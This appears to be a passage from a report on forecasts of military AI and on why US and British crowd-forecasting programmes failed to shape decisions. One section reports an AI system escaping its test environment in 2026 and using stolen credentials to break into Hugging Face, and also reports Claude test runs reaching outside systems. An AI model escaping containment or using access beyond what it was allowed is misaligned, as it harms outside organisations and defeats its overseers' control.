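The 17 per cent therefore better reflects what the crowd thought. Page's 17 experts averaged 10 per cent. Several people in the crowd reasoned that Russia or China would use such a drone first and that the United States would respond in kind. The administrator cancelled the question, so neither forecast has a score. If the military acknowledged nothing in the following year, the crowd's Brier score would have been 0.03 and the experts' 0.01. That difference is too small to show who understood the subject better.

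### Neural networks in nuclear command

In September 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and Metaculus published forecasts about AI and nuclear weapons. Metaculus used its Pro Forecasters, who have some of the best records on the platform. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes the wording of the forecasts and the forecasters' reasons.

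Two questions were about whether the United States and China would each have built a neural network into their nuclear command, control and communications by 1 January 2028. The network had to be an essential part of a task such as choosing targets, planning a missile's path or removing noise from a signal. Wargame simulations did not count. Credible public reports could settle either question at any time up to 1 January 2038.

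The median forecast was 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, but these figures covered only use that became public. The forecasters thought China more likely to use a neural network, because it had made AI a priority and had fewer old systems to replace. One forecaster gave the United States a 60 per cent chance of using one and a 35 per cent chance of this becoming public, which makes a 21 per cent chance of both. The same person's figures for China were 70 and 15 per cent, which makes about 10 per cent. An official who read the published forecasts as the chance that each country would use a neural network would greatly underestimate both chances, and might wrongly conclude that the United States was more likely to use one.

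Neither question can be settled as "no" before 2038, and the public evidence is too limited for a "yes". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) reports that AI improves China's command, surveillance and reconnaissance functions, but this does not show that a neural network has an essential nuclear role. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) reports that both governments still disclose little about the subject.

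In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general and one of Page's 17 experts, treats this as a sign of growing international consensus. But either country could keep the agreement and still use a neural network to clean up a radar signal, so the agreement should hardly change the forecasts.

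The same team forecast when each country would field an armed uncrewed naval vehicle outside tests and exercises. Its median date was September 2025 for the United States and May 2026 for China. Both dates have passed, but that is weak evidence about the forecasts' accuracy, because the forecasters thought each country only as likely as not to have fielded one by its median date. They gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States would first do so in November 2027 or later, and a 29 per cent chance that China would first do so after January 2028. Some forecasters suspected that both countries had already fielded such vehicles without public reports.

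### Fully autonomous weapons in a G-20 country

On 19 May 2025 Metaculus opened a question on when a G-20 country would "field fully-autonomous, no human-in-the-loop lethal military AI weapon systems". The median forecast, from only 17 forecasters, is May 2031. They put a 25 per cent chance on this happening before late April 2029, a 25 per cent chance on it happening after July 2037, and a 7.4 per cent chance on it not happening before 2050.

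Such a wide range may reflect disagreement about the word "field" as much as uncertainty about technology. The Kargu-2 is made in Turkey, a G-20 member. Since the 1980s, some ships' guns have been able to fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. Someone who counts either weapon as fielded could argue that the event happened before the question opened. Metaculus can leave the question open until 2050, so the forecasts may not be scored for decades.

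### Pentagon spending on AI

Most of the settled answers come from Foretell's questions about Pentagon spending on AI. The best result was on research contracts. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020), 83 forecasters divided their probabilities between five spending bands for the second half of 2020. They put 35 per cent on the correct band, $400 million to $500 million, and 33 per cent on more than $500 million. Their squared errors across the five bands add up to 0.59, where lower is better, compared with 0.80 for a forecast that gave each band 20 per cent. The task was easy by the end, because forecasting closed on 7 December, when only three weeks of spending remained.

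The crowd did much worse on grants for the same six months. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2020), the crowd's mean forecast was $94.6 million, but the actual figure was $41 million. Forecasters had reason to expect less, since the available data showed only $7.1 million in grants from January to late May.

The third settled question was about the share of leading American AI papers with Pentagon funding. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of highly cited U.S. AI publications* (2021) gives the share for 2021 as 4.4 per cent. The crowd's central forecast was 5.3 per cent, and the result fell well within its wide 80 per cent range of 3 to 10. The initiative also collected forecasts of 5.4 to 5.8 per cent for 2022 to 2024, but the results for those years are not yet settled.

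Administrators cancelled several similar questions because of problems with the data. Foretell repeated its grants question for the second half of 2021, but the data supplier kept adding old grants to its database, which changed the past figures forecasters were using (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021)). The programme then lost access to Bloomberg Government's contract data, which ended the repeat of the research-contracts question (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2021)).

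The same loss led to the cancellation of a question on the combined annual value of Pentagon contracts with Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual dollar amount of DoD contracts* (2021) gives that value as $878 million for the year to March 2021, and the crowd expected $1.4 billion for the year to mid-2024. None of these cancellations was related to military secrecy.

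| Forecast | Made | Crowd or median estimate | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military acknowledges that an autonomous drone killed someone, within a year | November 2021 | 17% | Cancelled |
| Neural network in US nuclear command by 2028 | September 2022 | 20% | Open, possibly until 2038 |
| Neural network in Chinese nuclear command by 2028 | September 2022 | 15% | Open, possibly until 2038 |
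| US fields an armed uncrewed naval vehicle | September 2022 | September 2025 | Date passed, outcome unclear |
| China fields an armed uncrewed naval vehicle | September 2022 | May 2026 | Date passed, outcome unclear |
| G-20 country fields fully autonomous lethal weapons | From May 2025 | May 2031 | Open |
| Pentagon AI research contracts, July to December 2020 | 2020 | 35% on $400–500 million | $400–500 million |
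| Pentagon AI grants, July to December 2020 | 2020 | $94.6 million | $41 million |
| Pentagon contracts with five large technology companies, year to mid-2024 | November 2021 | $1.4 billion | Cancelled |
| Pentagon-funded share of highly cited US AI papers, 2021 | 2021 | 5.3% | 4.4% |

These questions did not cover where the money went next. In 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in fiscal year 2026, the first time it had given them their own budget line. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) lists $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for autonomous vessels and $734 million for underwater systems, so nearly nine-tenths of the request was for uncrewed vehicles. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, found that federal AI spending was rising sharply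 and still concentrated on defence, though they judged that the government was at an experimental stage.

Foretell's successor, INFER, divided American competitiveness in AI into strategy, talent, innovation, protection of technology, microelectronics and related technologies, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. None of these six areas is about military use, although INFER took them from the report of the National Security Commission on AI.

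### AI guidance on drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Drone makers on both sides have responded with software that locks on to a target and steers the drone over the last part of its flight. A person usually still picks the target, so the autonomy is limited, but it matters a great deal to an army whose main defence against drones is jamming.

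None of the forecasts in the table covers the use of drones in the war in Ukraine. Foretell's questions covered only the US military, and Metaculus's question covers the G-20, which includes Russia but not Ukraine. Both were about weapons that attack without human involvement, whereas the drones that first appeared in large numbers in the war automate only part of an attack. The closest match is a question on the research tool Elicit, linked from the RAND Forecasting Initiative page, about whether any government would use a lethal autonomous drone by 2022. The answer depends on the unclear case of the Kargu-2 in Libya.

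The general idea was much older. Kott and Perconti collected a statement from the 1990s that swarms of armed drones would destroy many ground targets. But writers had predicted armed drones without giving a probability or a narrow date, and the later platforms, which did use probabilities, concentrated on full autonomy. These platforms did not forecast how many drones would be able to keep flying accurately after losing their radio link by, say, 2025, which an army could have used.

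### Language models in planning and targeting

The evidence that AI now helps with military planning is strong. In February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes how Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo, put data scientists beside its operations staff. The data scientists built about 33 applications in two weeks. One summarised diplomatic cables that might affect the command, such as those on where its aircraft could fly. Another summarised the past day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people several hours.

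Evidence about targeting is less clear. The applications ran on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which also uses computer vision to find possible targets. The Council on Foreign Relations says Anthropic's tools helped with the bombing of Iran, but that help could have been anything from summarising documents to ranking targets. The Intercept (2026) obtained contract documents showing that the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies go far beyond buying software, and quotes a critic who says engineers are working with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing".

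Officials describe uneven progress. In *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026), Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to Army intelligence, says automated target recognition has "really earned its place", while automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, calls AI an aid to people, not a replacement for them. These officials have reasons to promote their own projects, which makes the admission about intelligence analysis more believable.

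Foretell, INFER and the IST project did not ask when armed forces would use language models in a war. The IST questions mentioned choosing targets, but only for nuclear weapons, and Metaculus published those forecasts two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The omission was understandable in 2022 but less so later. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Pentagon gave each company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. This was seven months' notice that these models might be in use when the next war began. A programme could have used that time to ask which commands would adopt them and for which tasks.

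### AI agents that break into computer systems

Forecasters publicly predicted this development. In October 2024 Metaculus gave a 95 per cent chance that, before 2033, an AI system would be reported to have independently gained unauthorised access to another computer system. A market on the same event, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, stood at 88 per cent in April 2025.

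According to the OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an OpenAI system escaped the environment the company was keeping it in in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* adds that the system was working on an internal hacking challenge and combined several methods of attack to complete it. Nine days after the incident became public, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 of its own test runs had found three, or about one in 47,000, in which its Claude models had reached the internet and entered the systems of outside organisations.

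The forecasters expected the event but were less successful with its timing. The table shows four Metaculus questions.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of an independent AI break-in before 2025 | 5% in December 2024 | 29 | No |
| Report of an independent AI break-in before 2033 | 95% in October 2024 | Not shown | The July 2026 incident appears to meet it |
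| Date when an AI gains access outside its designated environment | Median July 2028, forecast in July 2025 | 14 | July 2026 |
| Date when an AI agent built on a language model first does significant real-world harm | Median May 2024, forecast in mid-2023 | 43 | Awaiting resolution |

On the third question, forecasters gave only a 25 per cent chance of a break-in before the end of January 2027 (Metaculus, *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems*, 2025). It happened in July 2026, and an official who had planned for the median date would have been two years late. On the last question, the forecasters of 2023 were two years too early if Metaculus decides that the July 2026 break-in was the first significant harm (Metaculus, 2023). But Metaculus could settle on an earlier case, because people had already used AI in cybercrime.

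The first question was easy because Metaculus opened it on 9 December 2024 and closed it the next day, so forecasters only had to judge whether a report would appear in three weeks. Their 5 per cent forecast, recorded in Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), earned a good score but is not evidence of foresight.

Fortune (2026) wrote that the 1984 film *The Terminator* now looks like a forecast of the incident. The Metaculus figures are more useful because they include dates and probabilities. Still, the break-ins happened during companies' own tests. They show that AI agents can attack real systems, which armed forces will want to know, but none of the questions covered whether a military would use such agents on purpose.

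### AI companies and the Pentagon

Forecasters studied the relationship between the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley more closely than the other three subjects. For *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?*, Page and Aiken (2021) asked the 17 experts in August 2021 where the relationship would stand in August 2026. Most expected it to improve, but none expected it to be much better or much worse.

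The relationship between the Pentagon and technology companies became much closer by most measures of money and technology. The four contracts of July 2025 were worth up to $800 million in total, nearly as much as the $878 million committed to the five large companies in the year to March 2021, although the $800 million is a ceiling over two years rather than committed money. In 2026 Google signed another AI contract with the Pentagon.

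On 27 February 2026, after a public dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, calls the step unprecedented. The designation ended Anthropic's military contracts and required defence contractors to stop using its models. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

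The experts rated a single relationship on a scale from worse to better, so their answers could not have captured both changes. Page's measure of contracts covered five companies but not Anthropic or OpenAI, even though the survey included an employee of each. The experts named China's behaviour, staff protests and public distrust as the main influences, but the break came from the terms of a contract.

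Employee protests seem to have mattered less than the experts expected. In 2018 a revolt by Google's staff led the company to pull back from military work. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees appeared to have limited leverage after the 2026 contract. So the majority were right that the relationship would improve, and Foretell's crowd may have been right to worry less about protests. But nobody in the study predicted that the government would try to exclude a leading AI company.

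Forecasting became easier once that dispute had started. Traders on a play-money market gave a 73 per cent chance that a judge would grant an injunction against the department, and a judge did. Such forecasts could help a company's lawyers, but they came too late to help officials avoid the dispute.

It is not yet known which organisation will build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered this question. They gave a 34 per cent chance to a project led by the US government, meaning one in which officials decide when training starts and stops and the government acquires the finished model. Their 90 per cent interval ran from 11 to 61 per cent, so the forecast rules out very little.

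### How much the record can prove

Only four of these forecasts have a published answer. Three are Foretell's questions on contracts, grants and papers, and the other is the Metaculus question about the last three weeks of 2024. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence of skill, because someone tossing a coin would get four yes-or-no questions right one time in 16. The grants forecast was also more than twice the true figure. Two of the four cover the same six months of Pentagon spending. None is about a weapon in service or in combat, which is what an army planning its defences most needs to know about.

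The four developments are also a biased sample, because all of them happened. A fair test would include false alarms, meaning events that forecasters gave a high probability but that never happened. Too few questions have been settled to estimate how common those are. The lack of a public question also does not prove that nobody asked, since officials on Britain's Cosmic Bazaar or a classified American system may have forecast drone guidance in Ukraine years ago without outsiders knowing.

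The public record is too small to show whether forecasters are good or bad at military AI. Its clearest weakness is the choice of questions. Foretell could ask about the number of grants because a database listed them, but nobody on these platforms forecast when drones would be able to keep flying after losing their radio link.

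## Getting forecasts to the people who decide

Even a programme with better questions would achieve little if officials never saw its forecasts or did not take them seriously. The ICPM, the US intelligence agencies' classified prediction market, had collected about 190,000 forecasts by 2018. But one person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that over the market's ten years, analysts cited it in only 10 to 20 of the completed intelligence reports that agencies issue to officials.

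The estimate comes from one interviewee, and citations are an imperfect measure of influence. An analyst could have checked the market and adjusted a judgement without mentioning it, and the same interviewee said that the market's output was awkward to cite under the agencies' rules for documenting sources. A citation also doesn't show that a forecast changed a decision. Still, the other programme of the period, the Good Judgment Project, did no better. The agencies circulated its training material to analysts, but none of the 25 interviewees knew of any attempt to put its polls' forecasts into finished reports.

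### Why no office took over the ICPM

IARPA launched the ICPM in 2010 with the part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that oversees analytic standards. IARPA's job is research, so it needed another office to run the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for all the agencies, took over the market but later handed it back. IARPA's leaders then decided that running a finished system was outside their mandate, and the funding ran out in 2020.

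Ciocca and colleagues say this is common among American forecasting programmes. Some advanced the science without a particular user in mind. More accurate probabilities were also harder to demonstrate to generals than a stealth aircraft. Finally, the offices that buy technology want it to be more mature than the research offices are willing to pay for, a gap that defence officials call the "valley of death".

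The ICPM was unusual because it had already crossed most of that gap. It worked and had regular users, but it closed because no office had the job of running it.

### What officials blamed

Samotin and colleagues drew five possible explanations from research on how organisations adopt technology, how people respond to risk, and how bureaucracies behave. Between June 2021 and May 2022 they interviewed 25 people who knew the ICPM or ACE, including analysts, military planners, ambassadors and a national security adviser. Half had worked in government for at least 12 years. The researchers then recorded which explanations each person's answers supported, and most supported more than one.

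| Explanation | Share of interviewees | Typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Officials did not know what to do with a percentage |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and officials did not know the platforms' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new tool |
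| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted a method they could not follow |

The comments on bureaucracy were often about blame. One official thought that middle managers might have feared a system that recorded their mistakes. Another said that a market gives a junior analyst's forecast the same weight as a senior one's, which threatens people who have built careers on their expertise. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, Tetlock similarly suggested that American agencies had stopped running tournaments because the results exposed how inaccurate experienced professionals were. These are guesses about other people's motives, and Tetlock may be biased because he led the team that won the tournament. But they fit the ICPM's history, in which two offices in turn declined to keep a market that was at least as accurate as the agencies' written reports.

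A simpler problem was that some people did not know the record. One analyst had assumed that the market's users were bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job". Another interviewee thought the agencies had tried too early, before Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* made the research widely known in 2015.

The percentages are imprecise. The gap between 60 and 48 per cent is three people, and Samotin and colleagues found that it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). They could show only that the top three explanations were more common than the bottom two. They also acknowledge that starting with five explanations could have made them miss others, and that the interviewees' opinions about the causes may be wrong.

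The interviews' main question is another weakness. The interviewers asked how to make new forecasting initiatives permanent, then treated the answers as evidence about why the old ones had not lasted. Someone who recommended finding a senior sponsor could therefore be counted as saying that lack of interest had been an obstacle. That inference is reasonable, but a person can think a sponsor would help the next programme without believing that the lack of one ended the ICPM.

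The two figures of 8 per cent are the least reliable. When asked what information should accompany a forecast in a report, most people wanted to know how the platform worked, who the forecasters were, or what evidence they had used. Ciocca and colleagues also report that policymakers and forecasting experts repeatedly mentioned ease of use. The difference probably arose because few people complain about the controls of a tool they have hardly used. Ciocca and colleagues' study and Samotin's seem to share at least some interviews, since both quote the same remark about allies, so they should not count as two independent findings.

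### Finding a senior champion

Most of the interviewees who mentioned lack of interest thought that a programme might need only one powerful supporter, such as an under-secretary with a budget. If a senior reader asked for the crowd's forecast in every report, analysts would have a reason to supply it. One official suggested putting forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary the president receives, because other offices would then want the same prominence.

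Another interviewee, who estimated the number of citations, thought that a few stories of forecasts that helped senior officials would persuade analysts better than any study of accuracy. That is probably true, but a programme that advertises only its successes leads officials to trust it too much. To tell such stories honestly, it could include its average score on all similar questions.

Relying on a champion is also risky because senior officials leave. The National Intelligence Council's decision to return the ICPM shows how easily an office can drop a programme it has formally accepted. One interviewee argued that only a legal requirement would last. A law would protect a programme from staff changes, but it couldn't make anyone read the forecasts.

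### Do decisions turn on 20 or 40 per cent?

One interviewee raised the more basic objection that most high-stakes foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent. Samotin and colleagues respond that even small differences between crowd forecasts, such as 30 against 35 per cent, carry reliable information, and that such differences have influenced national security professionals' decisions in experiments. The experiments show that the numbers can affect decisions, but not that they improve them.

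The airbase example showed that a new forecast matters only when it crosses the point at which acting becomes worthwhile. The same reasoning can put a value on a whole programme. Suppose a defence ministry faces a series of similar decisions, such as whether to buy protection against each new enemy drone that might be able to steer itself. Protection (the hedge) costs $200 million and prevents all the damage. Without it, the ministry loses $1 billion if the threat arrives. Buying the hedge is therefore worthwhile when the chance of the threat is above 20 per cent ($200 million divided by $1 billion).

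Suppose 15 per cent of these threats arrive. Without forecasts, the ministry can't tell which ones, and 15 per cent is below the threshold, so its best policy is never to hedge. This costs an average of 0.15 × $1 billion, or $150 million, per decision, compared with $200 million if it always hedged.

A forecasting programme then sorts the threats into two groups. Two thirds have a 5 per cent chance of arriving and one third have a 35 per cent chance, so the average is still 15 per cent. The ministry hedges only against the second group. Averaged over all decisions, the first group costs 2/3 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $33 million, and the second costs 1/3 × $200 million, or $67 million. The total is $100 million per decision, $50 million less than without the forecasts.

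The saving depends on how well the forecasts separate the cases. The table uses the same costs and average chance of 15 per cent.

| Forecasts | True chance, lower group (two thirds of cases) | True chance, higher group (one third) | What the ministry does | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15% | Never hedges | $150 million |
| Good | 5% | 35% | Hedges against the higher group | $100 million |
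| Fair | 10% | 25% | Hedges against the higher group | $133 million |
| Weak | 14% | 17% | Never hedges | $150 million |
| Worthless, but the ministry believes they are good | 15% | 15% | Hedges against the higher group | $167 million |

The forecasts in the fourth row are accurate but don't save any money, because both groups are below 20 per cent. The last row is worse than having no programme, because the ministry believes it has found the dangerous third of the threats but has picked them at random and spent money protecting itself from them. A programme should therefore show that its forecasts can separate likely from unlikely cases on a subject before it urges officials to act on them. None of the public forecasting programmes has yet shown this for weapons in service.

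The objection holds for some decisions. If the hedge cost $50 million, the threshold would be 5 per cent and the ministry would do best to buy it every time, so the good forecasts would be worth nothing. They would also be worth nothing if the hedge cost $200 million but prevented only half the damage, because the threshold would rise to 40 per cent and the ministry would never buy it. Programme staff can use this calculation to apply the value-of-information filter before they write a question.

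The calculation also suits some decisions better than others. A procurement office can estimate what protection costs and roughly what an attack would destroy. A diplomat deciding whether to threaten sanctions has no such figures, and the threat itself may change the chance of the event. The interviewee was discussing high-stakes foreign policy, where the objection is strongest.

Whether officials use forecasts matters as much here as how accurate the forecasts are. If the ministry used the good forecasts for only a third of its decisions, it would save about $17 million per decision on average, the same as if it used the merely fair forecasts every time. There is some reason to expect officials to ignore forecasts, because people often do. Samotin and colleagues cite a well-known study in which telling homeowners their risk of flooding had almost no effect on their willingness to buy flood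 insurance, which is also a hedge.

### Should analysts have to cite the crowd?

A rule could ensure that officials at least see the forecasts. Of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed, 60 per cent said analysts should have to mention a crowd forecast when one exists and explain any disagreement with it. Supporters thought this would bring disagreements into the open and make it harder for managers to pick the evidence that suited them. One said it was the only way to get analysts to invest in the tool. The researchers add that the rule would fit ODNI's existing standards, under which analysts are already expected to consider alternative explanations.

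Opponents of compulsion expected analysts to treat the requirement as a formality. One feared that it would make people take the forecasts less seriously, and another that it would cause resistance and do lasting harm to the platform.

The question combined two duties, and people may have felt differently about each. Ciocca and colleagues report that nearly everyone agreed analysts who disagree with a forecast should explain why, but officials worried that requiring analysts to include forecasts would be too rigid. A compromise would require an explanation only when the gap between the analyst's view and the forecast is large. If an analyst's report implied a 70 per cent chance of a Chinese deployment and the crowd said 65, she would not have to explain the difference. If the crowd said 30, she would have to write a paragraph explaining it, and that paragraph might be more useful to the reader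 than either number.

Such a rule would need a further limit for military AI. If a crowd has read only a few state media reports, an analyst with better evidence should not have to spend time rebutting its forecast. It would make sense to apply the rule only to types of question on which the crowd already has a good score. One interviewee wanted analysts to be trained in when to rely on a platform's forecasts and how to disagree with them.

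How forecasts are presented and published matters too. One policymaker preferred percentages rounded to the nearest 5, to avoid exaggerating their precision. Others wanted a chart of how the forecast had changed and a regular publication date. Ciocca and colleagues also recommend a tool that lets analysts copy a forecast into a report, which would help with the ICPM's citation problem.

### Cosmic Bazaar

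Britain's programme had a clearer place in government. Cosmic Bazaar, which opened in April 2020, belonged to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that leads on analytical methods across the British government. Its forecasters included civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies. They were asked, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date and how far Arctic sea ice would shrink (*The Economist*, "How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar", 2021).

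Participation grew. Ciocca and colleagues report more than 10,000 forecasts by April 2021 and 19,000 by that November, and INFER (2023) reports that the platform had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023. But registrations overstate activity. A former British intelligence officer wrote in Arc Digital that about 200 people were forecasting regularly when 1,300 had taken part, and that they worked on 30 to 40 questions at a time. They forecast anonymously, used only public information and could attend seminars on the subjects of the questions. One purpose was to keep attention on slower developments that the latest crisis would otherwise push aside, and military AI is often one of these.

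Many of the forecasters also wrote or read assessments. Involving them may have spread the method more effectively than sending reports to ministers, because an analyst who has seen her own scores may write differently afterwards. No one outside government can check this because the results were secret. The Arc Digital article concluded that it was probably too early to judge the programme's effect.

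Ciocca and colleagues presented Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States, mainly because so many departments took part. It has since closed, according to Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*, which cites an interview with Adam Siegel, who runs Cultivate Labs, the company that wrote the ICPM's software. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, may restart the work. Cosmic Bazaar found a suitable office, which the ICPM could not, but that did not make the programme permanent.

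Ingber also describes two European projects that start with what officials want to know, whereas the ICPM had to look for readers after it had the forecasts. On Sweden's Glimt, members of the public answer forecasting questions from Ukrainian officials, and Siegel says the answers feed into some of Kyiv's open-source analysis. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung holds workshops with government bodies about a strategic problem, such as NATO's future on its eastern flank, and turns the indicators they identify into questions for its platform. Siegel sells forecasting software, so his account is likely to be favourable.

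### From Foretell to RFI

Foretell's successor, INFER, made a similar promise when it began in 2022. The National Intelligence Council had announced in 2021 that it would try crowd forecasting again, and the University of Maryland laboratory that ran INFER planned three platforms. The public one opened in February 2022. Two more, for civilian agencies, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, were due later that year. In September 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) still described classified sites as a future goal. If they never opened, INFER did not have the internal users its founders had planned for.

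INFER sent government analysts periodic reports, including a series on Iran's nuclear programme and another on warning signs in semiconductor supply chains. In 2023 it began using language models to summarise forecasters' reasons, and added a chart showing which forecasts were pushing an issue in which direction. Users could ask for an alert when the crowd's forecast moved sharply. These features addressed a complaint about the ICPM, which had given officials a number without the reasoning behind it. RFI's archive records 183,752 written reasons for 200,901 forecasts, so readers could nearly always find out why the crowd held a view.

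INFER also put identical questions on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet to its own crowd and to Cosmic Bazaar's. The comparison could have shown whether officials and the public forecast technology differently. It seems to have been small, since the leading forecasters in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration* had answered only six questions each. INFER reported gaining "comparative insight" but did not say what it had learned.

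RAND took over the programme in February 2024 and renamed it that September. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) describes who used the forecasts. One RAND team wanted to know how Russian propaganda might affect Germany's 2025 election. Another was studying whether China could make its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips, and compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's analysts. A third was writing about security in Africa. An unnamed American government body asked about China's AI technology and several flashpoints, including the South China Sea and Syria.

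Most of the statements in the "Research Support and Impact" section of RAND's overview are about the future. The lithography results "will help inform" proposals, and the African forecasts were for commentaries that RAND planned to publish. RAND gives no example there of a decision that a forecast changed. This is not surprising, because the overview appeared only three months after the launch. But RFI's main customers were researchers rather than officials, so a forecast had to influence a RAND study, which then had to influence an official. The extra stage was another point at which a forecast could fail to have an effect.

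The programme also tried to improve the analysts themselves. It paid a group of 50 Pro Forecasters, who were consistently more accurate than the whole crowd in 2024, and hired six of them to mentor RAND's analysts. This may have been a sensible use of good forecasters, since they worked alongside the people writing the reports.

In May 2025 RAND still wanted the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) to become the world's leading crowd forecasting organisation on policy questions (RAND, 2025). RFI's *Forecasted Questions* shows that people were still updating forecasts on 24 February 2026. By August the platform had closed after seven seasons, leaving only an archive. The closing notice gave no reason. The platform may have closed because its funding ended, since INFER had relied on seed money from Open Philanthropy, or because AI forecasters could do similar work for much less money. There is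 no public evidence for either explanation.

The archive has no scores for 111 of the programme's 409 questions. Administrators cancelled some of them, and the outcomes of others were probably still unknown. One question open in February was about the regulation of a kind of biological research by the end of 2030. When a platform closes, no administrator is left to settle questions like that, and the same would be true of long-range questions about weapons.

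| | ICPM | Cosmic Bazaar | Foretell, INFER and RFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | IARPA and, for a time, the National Intelligence Council | The office that leads on British analytical methods | Georgetown University, then the University of Maryland, then RAND |
| How forecasts could reach officials | Analysts cited them in secret reports | Many forecasters were officials or analysts themselves | Reports to agencies and, later, RAND's research |
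| Public evidence of use | An estimated 10 to 20 citations | Participation figures | Descriptions of projects, with no named decision |
| End | 2020, when no office would take it over | Closed by 2026 | Closed between February and August 2026, with no reason in the closing notice |

Officials had expected a better outcome. Interviewees for Ciocca and colleagues' 2022 paper put the chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years at 74 per cent on average. The researchers thought this optimism probably reflected the apparent success of Cosmic Bazaar and the coming launch of INFER. Neither platform survived. The forecast could still come true, as the period runs until about 2032, but nobody defined what would count as adoption.

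### Proposals for another attempt

The Federation of American Scientists wrote a plan for the administration that took office in 2025. Under the plan, ODNI would pay a federally funded research centre, such as RAND or the non-profit MITRE, to run a new forecasting programme with one or more departments. Officials would help write the questions, have a simple way to request forecasts, see the results in their regular briefings and be trained to interpret them. The programme would also review how forecasts had affected decisions and what happened afterwards.

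The review is the most valuable part. After more than a decade of American programmes, the best public figure for their influence is one interviewee's guess about citations. A better measure would not be hard to produce. An official could record her intended decision before and after seeing the forecast, and the programme could count how often it changed. Some changes would be mistakes, so the programme would also need to record whether each one turned out well.

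The Federation opens its plan with a claim by Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, that making forecasts about individual strategies one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions of dollars, because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions. The hedge example shows why this is too simple. Greater accuracy saves money only when it moves a forecast across a threshold, though the savings can then be large. RAND was also a candidate to run the programme.

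The plan is weaker on the problem that ended the ICPM. The Federation recognises that internal politics defeated earlier attempts and recommends presenting crowd forecasts as an addition to traditional analysis. But the plan relies on ODNI's leaders to support the programme, and a research centre can't make an agency take over the programme when the pilot ends. One of the two centres the Federation suggested has since closed its forecasting platform.

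Choosing an office to run a future programme has also become harder. Ten of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees wanted ODNI to run it and eight wanted the National Intelligence Council, usually because they thought these offices could bring the agencies together. Nobody chose the Pentagon, and three people said it would be a poor home. But Reuters reported in *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (2026) that the CIA had stopped producing joint assessments with the council. The council would therefore have trouble persuading CIA analysts to cite its forecasts.

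In a RAND paper of May 2026, Stebbins and colleagues propose fitting forecasting into analysts' existing techniques, so no new organisation would have to host it. An analyst who has written three scenarios for China's drone forces could, for example, list the events that would distinguish them and give each a probability. The paper is for analysts and their managers, and its approach threatens fewer people than a prediction market in which junior staff can outscore their seniors. The approach also fits Mandel's finding that analysts who gave numerical probabilities on their own did about as well as the ICPM.

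Having analysts put forecasts in their own reports would remove the independent check. An analyst's forecast usually agrees with her report, so an official would not learn that several hundred other people disagree. An office would also have to collect the individual forecasts to build a scored record. The two proposals could work together if analysts forecast in their reports and a small central team kept the scores.

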